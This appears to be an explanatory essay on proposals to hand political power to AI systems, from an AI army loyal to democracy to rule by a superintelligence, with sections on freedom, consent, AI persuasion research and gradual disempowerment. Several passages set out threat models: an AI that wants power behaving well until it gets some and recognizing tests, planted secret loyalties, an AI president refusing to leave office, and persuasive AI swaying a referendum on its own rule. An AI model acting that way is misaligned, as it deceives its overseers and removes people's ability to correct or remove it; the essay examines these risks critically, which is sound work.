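**Kemalist AI** would be an AI army built to be loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or office. The name recalls Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic, and the army officers after him who saw themselves as its guardians. The AI soldiers would refuse any order they judged to be an attack on democracy. Humans would still elect governments, pass laws and set taxes. Alexander thinks this would be less of a change than it seems, because democracies already depend on what their soldiers believe, but the new arrangement would be more final.

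The Turkish example also suggests how this could go wrong, since officers overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 in the name of protecting the republic. An AI army would have to make similar judgements. If a president postponed an election during an epidemic, or a parliament packed the supreme court with its supporters, reasonable people could disagree about whether this was a coup, and the army would decide. Loyalty to one country's democracy also would not protect other countries, since the voters might choose to invade them.

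No majority could ever undo this handover unless the army would disarm when a lawful government told it to. But if it would, a would-be dictator could win one election, disband it and build an army of his own. The same trade-off applies to any off switch that the people control through their government, because anyone who captures the government can use it too. Requiring two large majorities several years apart would make it harder for a dictator to disband the army, but also harder for everyone else to correct an army with a mistaken idea of democracy.

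**President Claude.** Even with a loyal army, corrupt politicians could still make the laws, and Alexander worries that they would win elections with AI-optimized propaganda. So he imagines a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president. Voters choose between four human politicians and a future version of Anthropic's Claude, which he stipulates is perfectly aligned. It is smarter than its rivals, cannot lie and wants nothing for itself. It consults others where it is weak, and has thoughtful views on when to follow its own conscience and when to defer to the public. You also agree with more of its policies than with those of any other candidate. Alexander asks whether you would vote for it.

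Alexander expects readers to suspect a hidden flaw, and replies that machines needn't share human failings. He compares this to cutting a straight edge, which nobody can do perfectly by hand but a machine can do almost perfectly. He also sees danger in voting for more of the same politicians. He thinks bad leaders have already caused deaths and reduced prosperity and freedom, and that fifty more years of decline at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation.

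An AI president could decide whatever a human president can, including appointments, vetoes and the use of the armed forces. Humans would keep the legislature, the courts and the next election, so in principle they could undo the handover within a few years, but they would have to vote out a candidate that might be far more persuasive than any rival. If it lost and refused to leave, a Kemalist army could remove it, but not if the president and the soldiers were copies of the same model and shared the same flaw. Buying AI systems from several independent providers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would therefore still matter after a handover.

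**Parliament of Angels.** Elected representatives may be corrupt or out of touch, but voters don't have time to study every law themselves. In California, where people can vote directly on proposals, interest groups try to exploit voters' lack of time. Alexander caricatures such a proposal as an End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and, hidden near the bottom, gives $10 billion to the group that wrote it. Opponents defeat most of these attempts, but only after a lot of work.

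His alternative is to give each citizen an AI representative. Citizens might train it by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favourite commentator and a few points on which they disagree. It would then vote as they would if they were cleverer, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's AIs. The AIs would write and pass most laws, but citizens could override their own representative on any issue and vote directly, so they would keep an equal share of power.

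This proposal is easier to undo than most of the others, but people have to pay attention to override their representatives. If the parliament passed a thousand pages of law every day, people would catch only a few of the votes they disagreed with, and they might not know what to do about those. Suppose a steelworker wants tariffs on foreign steel, and her AI votes against them because it concludes she would oppose them if she understood the economics. She can override it, but she trained it to make better judgments than she does, so she has some reason to trust it even when it seems to be betraying her.

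In political philosophy, a "night-watchman state" protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. An AI built on this model would have a monopoly on force, and people would run everything else. They could set up a monastery, a commune or a city of billionaires, as long as they didn't attack anyone.

An AI like this would have fewer powers than a president. But to stop every would-be tyrant, including elected ones, it would need to be something no government could remove. It would also decide the limits of its own authority, and powerful technology would make those limits harder to set. It might have to decide whether somebody who creates a conscious being in a computer and torments it has committed violence, or whether a community may study a dangerous virus in its own lab. If the AI defined violence broadly, it could end up regulating most of life.

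In the strongest version, as Parekh summarizes it, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. The AI could decide anything, including what humans keep and whether they can undo the handover. Humans would be subordinate by definition, although the AI might well give them a digital paradise.

The argument from coups supports the weaker proposals much better than this one. A trustworthy AI army would be enough to stop a dictator, so people who feared only coups could settle for Kemalist AI. Defenders of going further have to show that AI systems would govern better than people and, in the case of God, that they would know what people want better than people themselves do.

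### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, tried to say what such an AI should aim for. If the programmers gave it their own values, one small group would choose for everybody, perhaps forever, and would preserve its moral mistakes. For example, if slaveholders had built the first superintelligence, it might still be enforcing slavery.

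Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. To show how a choice can differ from a deeper wish, he described someone who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, but guesses wrong and asks for the empty one. An AI that followed the person's volition rather than the literal request would hand over the box with the diamond.

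"Coherent" means that the AI would act only where people's improved wishes agreed strongly enough. It would need more agreement to push humanity towards a narrow range of futures than to rule out a few terrible ones. It could prevent a plague if nearly everybody would, on reflection, want that, but it would leave religion alone if their improved wishes still conflicted over it. Yudkowsky also hoped that counting everyone's wishes would give people less reason to fight over who programs the AI, which is part of the problem that Alexander's AI army is supposed to solve.

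The diamond example is persuasive because the person can open the box and agree that the AI was right. Many political decisions can't be checked this way. An AI might conclude that people would give up eating meat or having children if they understood more. Actual people might hate the resulting laws, and the AI would be claiming the consent of improved people who don't exist. Its conclusions could also depend on how it imagines people being improved. Someone who learned about animal suffering before human poverty might end up with different priorities from someone who learned about poverty first, and it is not clear which person the AI should follow.

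The steelworker in the Parliament of Angels faces a smaller version of this problem, but she can override her AI. Yudkowsky considered letting a "last judge" look at the likely outcome and cancel the project if it seemed terrible. That would catch an obvious disaster before the AI took over, but not one that developed later.

### How anyone could check before handing over

This case assumes that the AI is aligned, and nobody knows how to verify that. People would have to judge an AI's motives mostly from its behaviour, because no tool can measure them directly.

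Even a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence about rare failures. If an AI's true failure rate per important decision is *f*, the chance that it gets *n* such decisions all right is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, so 3,000 perfect decisions give about 95% confidence that the AI fails less than once in 1,000 decisions. The same confidence that it fails less than once in a million would require three million perfect decisions in a row, and an AI ruler that nobody can remove might make that many in an afternoon.

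This calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the tests resemble the real situation. An AI that wanted power would have a good reason to behave well until it got some, and a clever enough one might recognize a test. No test can fully reproduce the moment when humans lose the ability to stop the AI, since the testers always keep that ability. Someone might also have planted a secret loyalty, like the one in the military robots that pass their security tests. Verifiers would have to rule out both an accidental flaw and deliberate sabotage by the AI's makers.

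Handing over power gradually would help somewhat. An AI could run a town for four years, then a region, then a country, and people could stop the handover whenever they saw something they disliked. They would learn a lot about its competence but less about its motives, because an AI waiting for irreversible power would also govern the town well.

Defenders of handover can reply that people can't verify human rulers either, and that refusing a handover wouldn't avoid the problem, because any human who commands an army of AI soldiers has to trust the soldiers. A would-be dictator might be especially careless about this, since he would be in a hurry and would have replaced the people who could have warned him. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but thinks the alternatives people have suggested are all either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception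 he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

The arithmetic of coups gives this reply some force. Suppose that a handover would end the risk of coups but carries a one-off chance *q* that the AI is misaligned. If the two disasters are equally bad, handing over is safer over *n* years whenever

*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 1% yearly risk of a coup, the chance of at least one coup over a century is about 63%. On these assumptions, people should prefer an AI with a 60% chance of being misaligned to a hundred years of human rule.

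The main problem with that conclusion is that it treats the decision as now or never. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 40% today, but ten years of research would reduce it to 10%. Waiting those ten years carries a 9.6% risk of a coup, and handing over authority afterwards brings the total risk to about 19%, less than half the risk of handing it over immediately. Another reason to wait is that a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, whereas a dictator would probably want to keep some people alive. But waiting is worthwhile only if people can prevent coups in the meantime and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence first.

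### Buying time with AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes one way to get that time. The team, which includes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who admires the team, mentions Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" about events between 2021 and 2025, although that is a much shorter period than the new scenario covers.

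In a summary of the plan for a podcast, Rodriguez and Cox say it caps AI in the mid-2030s at a level they call "top-expert-dominating". These systems are like the best human experts, but cheaper and faster, and their number doubles once or twice a year. If the cap holds for five years, their number would grow by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000. Researchers would have several years to study very capable systems and use them for alignment research before anyone built one that could outwit everybody.

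Even with the slowdown, the economy would already be growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33, doubling roughly every fourteen months. Countries would limit growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for computing power, in which governments fix the total amount and users trade permits for their share. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans would still have jobs. Everyone else would live on a citizens' dividend, a payment funded by the proceeds of this growth that would more than cover their material needs.

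The dividend would make people rich without giving them any power over whoever paid it. Alexander argues that democracies are safe partly because tyrants need workers, and under Plan A that protection would mostly disappear several years before anyone built a superintelligence. Human soldiers would then matter more than they do now. If governments also automated their armies during the pause, people would face the risk of a coup while trying to reduce the risk of misalignment. The extra years are therefore safest if humans keep control of weapons and critical infrastructure until they have solved verification, which nobody can guarantee will happen by 2040.

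The people who wrote Plan A recommend it because they think every alternative is worse, but they are not very confident in it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group puts the chance of the world adopting Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments followed it. Together, these estimates imply only about a 4 to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

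## The case that rule by a kind superintelligence would still take away freedom

Most of the argument over handing power to an AI system is about whether it would govern well. Some critics would object even if it governed perfectly, because they think people who live under a power they can't check are unfree, however kindly it treats them. Whether these critics are right depends on what freedom means, and political philosophers have used the word in at least three ways.

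### Three meanings of freedom

*Non-interference* means nobody stops you from doing what you choose. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham understood freedom this way in the late eighteenth century, and concluded that laws make people less free by restraining them. *Non-domination* means nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, even if they never use it. *Self-government* means taking part in the decisions of your own political community. According to Dahl and Nexø, Benjamin Constant and Isaiah Berlin made the contrast between self-government and non-interference standard in political theory, and non-domination differs from both.

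The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done much to revive non-domination, traces it to ancient Rome. In an interview, Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he describes a slave whose master is gentle, lets him do nearly anything and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. Nobody interferes with this slave, so by Bentham's definition he is free. The Romans thought he was unfree, because he could do as he liked only as long as his master let him. Pettit finds the same complaint in the American colonies in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the unpopular Stamp Act but declared at the same time that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished, so the colonists still had a master even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

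In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interfering with a choice as removing an option, replacing it (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a choice, in his account, if it could interfere more or less at will. Domination makes a person unfree when it extends to the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. Pettit considers people secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

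Suppose that a superintelligence grants every wish that doesn't harm somebody else. If it is honest, people could face less interference than anyone does today. Honesty matters because misrepresenting someone's options counts as interference. Tegmark's protector god probably interferes with people often, because it secretly steers events. His benevolent dictator probably does too, because its device threatens anyone who disobeys.

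People wouldn't have non-domination even under a perfectly honest ruler, because the superintelligence could stop granting wishes tomorrow and nobody could make it start again. On Pettit's account, someone who lives under another's power for years is unfree the whole time, even if they find out only afterwards. People could go on holding elections, but they wouldn't have self-government, because their decisions would take effect only if the superintelligence allowed them to.

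Even if the superintelligence granted humans their freedom and stopped ruling, it would still be far more capable than anyone else and could start again whenever it chose. When a Roman master freed a slave, the courts and other citizens could stop him from changing his mind. Humans freed by a superintelligence would have no such protection. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that philosophers who value non-domination usually want to reform the institution that has too much power, but that reform won't help if the power comes from a permanent gap in ability. By the strictest standard, people would lose their freedom as soon as an uncontrolled superintelligence existed, whether or not it governed them.

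### Rights and permissions

A tenant with a lease and a guest in the spare room may be equally comfortable, but the guest is there only by the owner's permission and has to leave when the owner says so. The tenant has a right to stay and can go to court if the owner wants them out, and the police can enforce the judgment if the owner ignores it. A right against somebody powerful therefore depends on a third party who is willing and able to overrule that person.

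No human court could play that role against a superintelligence that had the final say. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, a study of whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, Chesterman (2026) points out that licensing, liability and sanctions all assume that a state can compel obedience. A superintelligence might predict and defeat any attempt to limit it, or manipulate the officials in charge. Making it a legal person, as the law does with companies, wouldn't solve this, since someone would still have to enforce any judgment against it.

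Chesterman also discusses building legal principles into AI systems, so that they obey the law because they accept it. This might work very well, but people's rights would then depend on the systems' values, and people could do nothing if those values changed. Animals are in a similar position today. The law requires people to treat them humanely, but when campaigners went to court on behalf of two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, the judges acknowledged the animals' intelligence and still refused to recognize them as legal persons. Chesterman suggests that the question may one day be whether machines recognize humans.

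A kind superintelligence might protect people from one another better than any police force does, making their rights against other people stronger than ever. But most fundamental rights also protect people from their ruler, and under a superintelligence those protections would become permissions it could withdraw.

A kind superintelligence could make people much safer by curing diseases and preventing nearly all murders. But the right to life also limits what rulers may do. If the system concluded that one person's death would save a thousand others, that person could plead with it but would have no one else to appeal to.

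A superintelligence might violate the integrity of people's bodies and minds because it is kind. Suppose a man with severe depression refuses treatment because he thinks his sadness is an honest response to his life. The superintelligence knows that a small change to his brain would make him happy, and that he would be grateful afterwards. Its kindness gives it a strong reason to make the change, whereas an indifferent ruler would leave him alone. His refusal would protect him only if the superintelligence chose to respect it. An emulation would be even more exposed, because whoever ran the computer could edit its mind directly.

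A kind superintelligence could change people's beliefs just by choosing which true facts to mention in answering their questions. People might keep freedom of thought in the sense that nobody would punish them for their beliefs, but they could hardly enforce a right against an influence they hadn't noticed.

Freedom of expression would also survive in one sense, since a secure and kind ruler would have little reason to silence its critics. But the critics would have to trust it, because they couldn't stay anonymous. The writer Jack Despain Zhou reports that an AI model, Fable 5.2, can often identify him as the author from as few as ten or twelve messages. He now assumes that everything he writes can be traced to him. People who feared their rulers have published anonymously for centuries, and they may lose that protection well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

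Freedom of movement lets people escape a government they can't change, as refugees do. A wish-granting superintelligence could let people travel almost anywhere, but if it governed the whole world, they could never escape its rule.

Roman law allowed slaves to manage a fund called a *peculium*, and some ran businesses with it. A slave could grow rich this way, but the fund legally belonged to the master. Someone with a palace and a private spaceship would be in the same position if the superintelligence could take the property back and no court could make it return it.

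An AI judge might make trials between two people fairer than they have ever been. But if a person had a dispute with the superintelligence, it would be judging its own case. Courts have already had to decide how far to trust software. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit more crimes. The court required warnings about the program's limits, and Rost describes the result as letting COMPAS inform sentences without determining them. That arrangement works only if judges can tell when the program is wrong. A second superintelligence might be able to judge the first, but people would then depend on the two staying independent.

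A superintelligence's kindness can't replace the right to vote as it can other rights. If it kept everyone healthy, people would have most of what a right to health care is for. But a vote is a share of the final say, which people don't have if the superintelligence can overrule the result. An election would then be only an opinion poll, even if the superintelligence followed the result every time.

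People might try to keep their rights by writing limits on a superintelligence into a constitution. Rost examines a modest form of this arrangement, in which the superintelligence has only a few tasks, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human governments do everything else, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost expects the limits to erode even though he assumes that the system is trying to do its job.

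Rost compares this system with a central bank. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. If the bankers explain themselves badly, the legislators can still replace them, so one safeguard makes up for another. With a superintelligence, the safeguards would tend to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to judge its work. It might also influence the statistics they used to judge it. Success would be a problem too, because every legislature that saw it do the job well would have good reason to give it another task.

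Rost argues that it is fair to apply standards of democratic accountability to a superintelligence, even though people by definition can't understand it, because the same standards produce mixed results for human institutions and so don't condemn everything. His argument is convincing for a task like managing the world economy, where nobody could say what would have happened otherwise. It is weaker where people can check results without following the reasoning, as when they test whether a vaccine works without understanding how the superintelligence designed it.

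### Whether greater intelligence justifies rule

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argued in a Harvard lecture against what he calls the silent consensus, the belief that humans will inevitably lose their leading role in the world and can at best hope for a kind machine in charge. He says that people in the AI industry often hold this belief but seldom state it. He compares people in such a future to passengers in a very nice car who have no control over where it is going. OpenAI published the text in November 2026 as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own.

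Ball argues that human standing has never depended on being the most intelligent. Nobody stops being a citizen because a neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost discusses, calls it the expert/boss fallacy to assume that knowing better gives someone the right to rule. A doctor may know better than you what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to give you orders.

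This is a good argument against the view that intelligence alone confers authority, but it doesn't show that something cleverer than people may never govern them. The neighbour with better judgement could become mayor without anyone losing their standing, as long as voters chose her and could replace her. Ball's argument is therefore a better reason to demand accountability than to insist on human rulers.

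Ball also argues that humans should stay in charge because they built civilization and are its stewards. He anticipates the objection that AI systems have read nearly everything humans wrote, and accepts that these systems are also heirs to civilization in some sense. But contributing to civilization can't be what gives an individual rights, because a newborn has built nothing and has as much standing as anyone. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with Ball's conclusion but criticizes him for giving no appealing account of why human primacy is worth keeping. Ball's more promising suggestion is that people's lives can go better or worse, and they bear the consequences of their own decisions. That explains why people should have a say in those decisions, whether or not they would choose best.

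In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) also objects to AI rule, but because he thinks no mind has a single will that an AI could follow. In his view, every person and every society is a coalition of conflicting wishes. A permanent peace between those wishes would therefore have permanent losers, who would be right to resist. He concludes that no human or machine can be trustworthy enough to hold authority over everyone.

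If a superintelligence settled a bitter dispute over who should control a holy city, the losing side would lose forever, however courteously the system explained its decision. In a democracy or a negotiation, the losers can usually hope to do better next time. Yudkowsky's proposal partly avoids this problem, because his AI would act only where people's improved wishes agreed. But leaving a dispute alone can also favour one side. If people disagree about whether animals have rights, an AI that does nothing lets animal farming continue.

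Zhou concludes more than his premise supports, since an AI like Yudkowsky's could still follow the wishes people share. His argument is strongest against giving one system authority over everything, and it applies equally to a human dictator.

Teslo is more concerned with how such a government would come about. She asks what democracy would mean if people lived comfortably in a civilization whose direction they no longer decided, and when most of humanity would have agreed to this. A few companies and governments could build the system before anyone else had a say. Some people in the industry share her objection. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

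### Whether people could consent

A defender of AI rule could answer Teslo by proposing a worldwide referendum. If a large majority voted yes, AI rule might seem as legitimate as any elected government. But voters would probably discuss the question with AI systems first, and those systems are already better than people at changing minds.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who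 had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Most of these groups could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
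|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters still lost after eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p.

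The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

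Suppose that 30% of voters in a referendum favour AI rule and 70% oppose it. If every opponent had one such conversation with an AI and 48% of them changed sides, support would rise to about 64%. With human persuaders it would reach only 47 to 54%. This example is deliberately extreme. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, voters would hear from both sides, and they may hold firmer views about who should rule the world than about British policy. The participants were also online volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend might be more persuasive than either a stranger or an AI.

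When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. That is reassuring for ordinary politics, where voters can change their minds at the next election, but an irreversible handover needs their agreement only once. A second vote a year later would be better evidence of what voters really wanted, if AI systems weren't still campaigning.

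Persuasion doesn't always make consent invalid. A surgeon may talk a frightened patient into an operation, and the patient's agreement still counts if the surgeon told the truth and the patient could ask another doctor. Voters considering AI rule might have no other expert to ask, except perhaps another AI. Their agreement would then say little about whether the proposal was good. In terms of probability,

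odds that a proposal is good after a yes vote = odds before × (chance of a yes vote if it is good ÷ chance of a yes vote if it is bad).

Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. If good proposals win 70% of referendums and bad ones win 30%, a yes vote raises the chance that the proposal is good from 50% to 70%. If a superintelligence could get a yes vote for 95% of good proposals and 90% of bad ones, the chance rises only to about 51%. An honest superintelligence wouldn't campaign for a bad proposal, but voters could rely on that only if they already knew it was honest, and the vote would do little to confirm its honesty.

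Even a well-informed majority couldn't consent for everyone. Zhou writes "I do not consent", and others would refuse too. Democracies can reasonably bind people who voted against a law, partly because those people can campaign to repeal it. Opponents of a permanent handover couldn't get it repealed, and children born later would never have had a vote. Pettit thinks consent isn't enough anyway. In the Persuasion interview, he says that signing a contract doesn't make what follows acceptable if the contract gives one side dominating power over the other. Consent might make AI rule more legitimate, but people still wouldn't be free in Pettit's sense, just as someone who freely sells himself into slavery is still a slave.

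### Replies in defence of AI rule

Defenders can reply that people already live under powers they don't control. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports that the economist Glen Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in the form of corporations, democracies and religions. He uses this to argue for keeping AI systems closely connected to people, but it also suggests that living under something more capable than oneself is normal. Non-domination may also be an impossible standard. Enough of your neighbours acting together could overpower you at any time, so everyone already depends on other people's goodwill.

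Ball accepts that no "we" is in charge of the world, but says that humans are collectively still its main actors. Human institutions also depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, as Alexander's argument about coups assumes. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper that applies the idea of non-domination to AI, calls people's ability to exercise power in return over whoever governs them "antipower". People have some antipower against nearly every human institution, but would have none against a superintelligence that didn't need them.

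The reply does show that freedom comes in degrees and that many people have little of it now. Someone in a brutal dictatorship already has a ruler he can't remove, and under a kind AI he would at least be safe from torture, but people in a well-run democracy would have much more freedom to lose.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, gives a reason to think that AI rule might be less objectionable than human rule. He thinks people have a claim against subordination, by which he means ranking beneath another individual human being. A superintelligence couldn't subordinate anyone in this sense, and if it treated everybody alike, it might even end some hierarchies among people. But Kolodny also accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, so people could still have a complaint against AI rule.

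A more serious reply is that a superintelligence could differ from the slave's master, who can interfere at will and whose kindness might not last. Suppose engineers built one that was unable to act against people's interests. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on how AI systems can help or wrong people, defines domination as shaping someone's conduct for your own ends without regard for that person's idea of a good life. It defines assistance as supporting the person's ability to live by that idea. By those definitions, a reliably helpful superintelligence would assist people without dominating them.

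Pettit's standard is harder to meet because it depends on what the ruler could do. In the Persuasion interview, the host, Yascha Mounk, brings up the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wanted to renounce the power that English law gave him over his wife but had no way of doing so. Even though he meant well, she still had to rely on his character. A superintelligence that only promised to behave well would leave people in her position. A design that removed its power over people could do better.

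Whether it would remove the power depends on who could change the design. If the superintelligence could change it, people would again be relying on its character. If people could change it and the superintelligence couldn't stop them, they would have the final say, and the AI wouldn't be ruling. If nobody could change it, the superintelligence might not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, but people would have to live forever with its designers' idea of their interests. That idea would matter to the depressed man who refuses treatment, because a system that follows his interests might treat him and one that follows his wishes would not.

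So this reply works for specific limits that people can check. A superintelligence with no physical means of altering people's brains couldn't dominate people in that respect, as long as it couldn't acquire the means. The reply doesn't work for a general duty to serve people's interests, because the superintelligence would decide what those interests were.

The hardest objection for critics to answer is that ending suffering may matter more than non-domination. Respekt's *Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly*, an article in Czech, describes a hypothetical red button offered to Americans. Pressing it would make China the world's only hyperpower and give Americans new medicines, cheap energy and long lives of luxury, but they could never take back the control they gave up. A healthy and prosperous American might refuse, while one whose child was dying of a disease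 that the new medicines would cure might press it at once. It would be callous to tell her to care more about domination. Rost calls the appeal to good results the strongest case for AI governance.

The critics should concede that non-domination doesn't justify unlimited suffering. But besides AI rule and the world as it is today, there is a third option, in which a superintelligence invents the medicines and lets people decide how to use them. A cure for malaria works just as well if its inventor has no political power. Giving the system the final say helps only where people would refuse, misuse or fail to share what it offered, as when two governments preferred to keep fighting a war. Those cases could still involve a great deal of suffering, and Alexander would add that whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might use it to become a dictator.

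Being able to remove a ruler also protects people against suffering. If the mother gave up control to save her child, and the superintelligence turned out to be wrong about what makes human lives good, neither she nor her grandchildren could correct it.

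## The case that people would lose control without anyone deciding it

People could lose control to AI without anyone proposing it. A bank might let an AI system approve its loans, a ministry might let one draft its regulations, and a newspaper might let one choose its front page. Each decision may be sensible, and none puts an AI in charge of the country. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence through many such decisions, without a revolt or a single transfer of power.

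*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to run, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

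### How institutions could stop needing people

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what companies make. If AI systems do the same work better for less money, a company that keeps its human staff will lose customers to one that doesn't. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, describes a spiral in which AI speeds business up until only more AI can keep pace. Companies could then replace their human managers too, "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority", but because keeping them costs too much. Once wages have shrunk, people's purchases make up a smaller share of all spending, and companies may earn more by building robots and data centres for one another than by making what people want.

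Culture has depended on people too, because ideas spread through human minds. An idea that ruined everyone who adopted it tended to die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes critical of much of the argument, agrees that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that AI would remove this constraint. An automated society could keep growing even if its most popular ideas left people lonely, childless or unable to look after themselves. AI systems might also produce most of the songs, news and arguments that people come across, and those that held attention best would spread whether or not they did anyone any good.

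Governments need people's taxes, as well as the workers and soldiers in Alexander's argument about coups, and this limits how badly they can treat people. Gradual disempowerment could weaken that limit without anyone plotting a coup. Even ministers who would never consider one would have less reason to give in to a strike that cost the treasury nothing.

If people lost influence over the economy, the media or the government, the other two would become harder to correct. Suppose people who have lost their jobs want higher taxes on automated companies. The companies pay for a campaign against the tax, the AI systems that write most of the news rarely cover it because few people read those stories, and the government fears losing revenue if the companies leave. In the past, the same people could have gone on strike, started their own newspaper or voted the government out. In this scenario, a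 strike would have no effect on the companies, hardly anyone would read the newspaper, and the next government would depend on the same companies for revenue.

Politicians might not notice that people are losing control. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines a world around 2049 in which governments rush relief to any sector that visibly collapses but overlook the slow loss of human influence. Elections still happen, and representatives approve whatever the AI systems recommend. This is a scenario, so it shows how the decline could escape notice but not how likely that is.

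People could end up subordinate to AI even if no AI had ever tried to rule them. They might keep the legal right and physical access needed to switch a system off, but have no other way to run the power grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that dependence can weaken people's control without reducing their formal authority.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues overestimate how well present institutions serve people and correct their own mistakes. If so, people have less to lose but are also less likely to stop the decline once it begins. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this kind of account for describing a gradual human decline while AI progresses uninterrupted. Mass unemployment might instead cause riots, bank failures or a political backlash that stopped AI companies from building anything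 for years.

### How well the oil comparison fits

Some governments already get most of their money from rents, mostly from oil, and need little work from their citizens to collect it. Political scientists call them *rentier states*. Kulveit and colleagues use them to suggest what might happen once governments live on revenue from AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI models, makes the same comparison and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them.

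That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are well off by world standards and the state gives many of them jobs and subsidized services. But they can't vote out the monarchs who rule them. The Gulf states suggest that a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may treat them generously while giving them little say, which is much closer to comfortable subordination than to destitution. Venezuela is poor, but it held competitive elections for decades while living largely on oil, so oil can't be the whole explanation there either.

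Norway is the best counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969, long after all its adults had gained the vote. It has remained a democracy and saved much of the oil money in a public fund. Institutions that exist before the revenue arrives can apparently survive it, which is encouraging for existing democracies.

But Norway still depends on its citizens. Most of them have jobs and pay taxes, and they staff the army and the police. Even the Gulf monarchies depend on millions of foreign workers. A state with a fully automated economy and army wouldn't depend on any workers, so no oil state has been through what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

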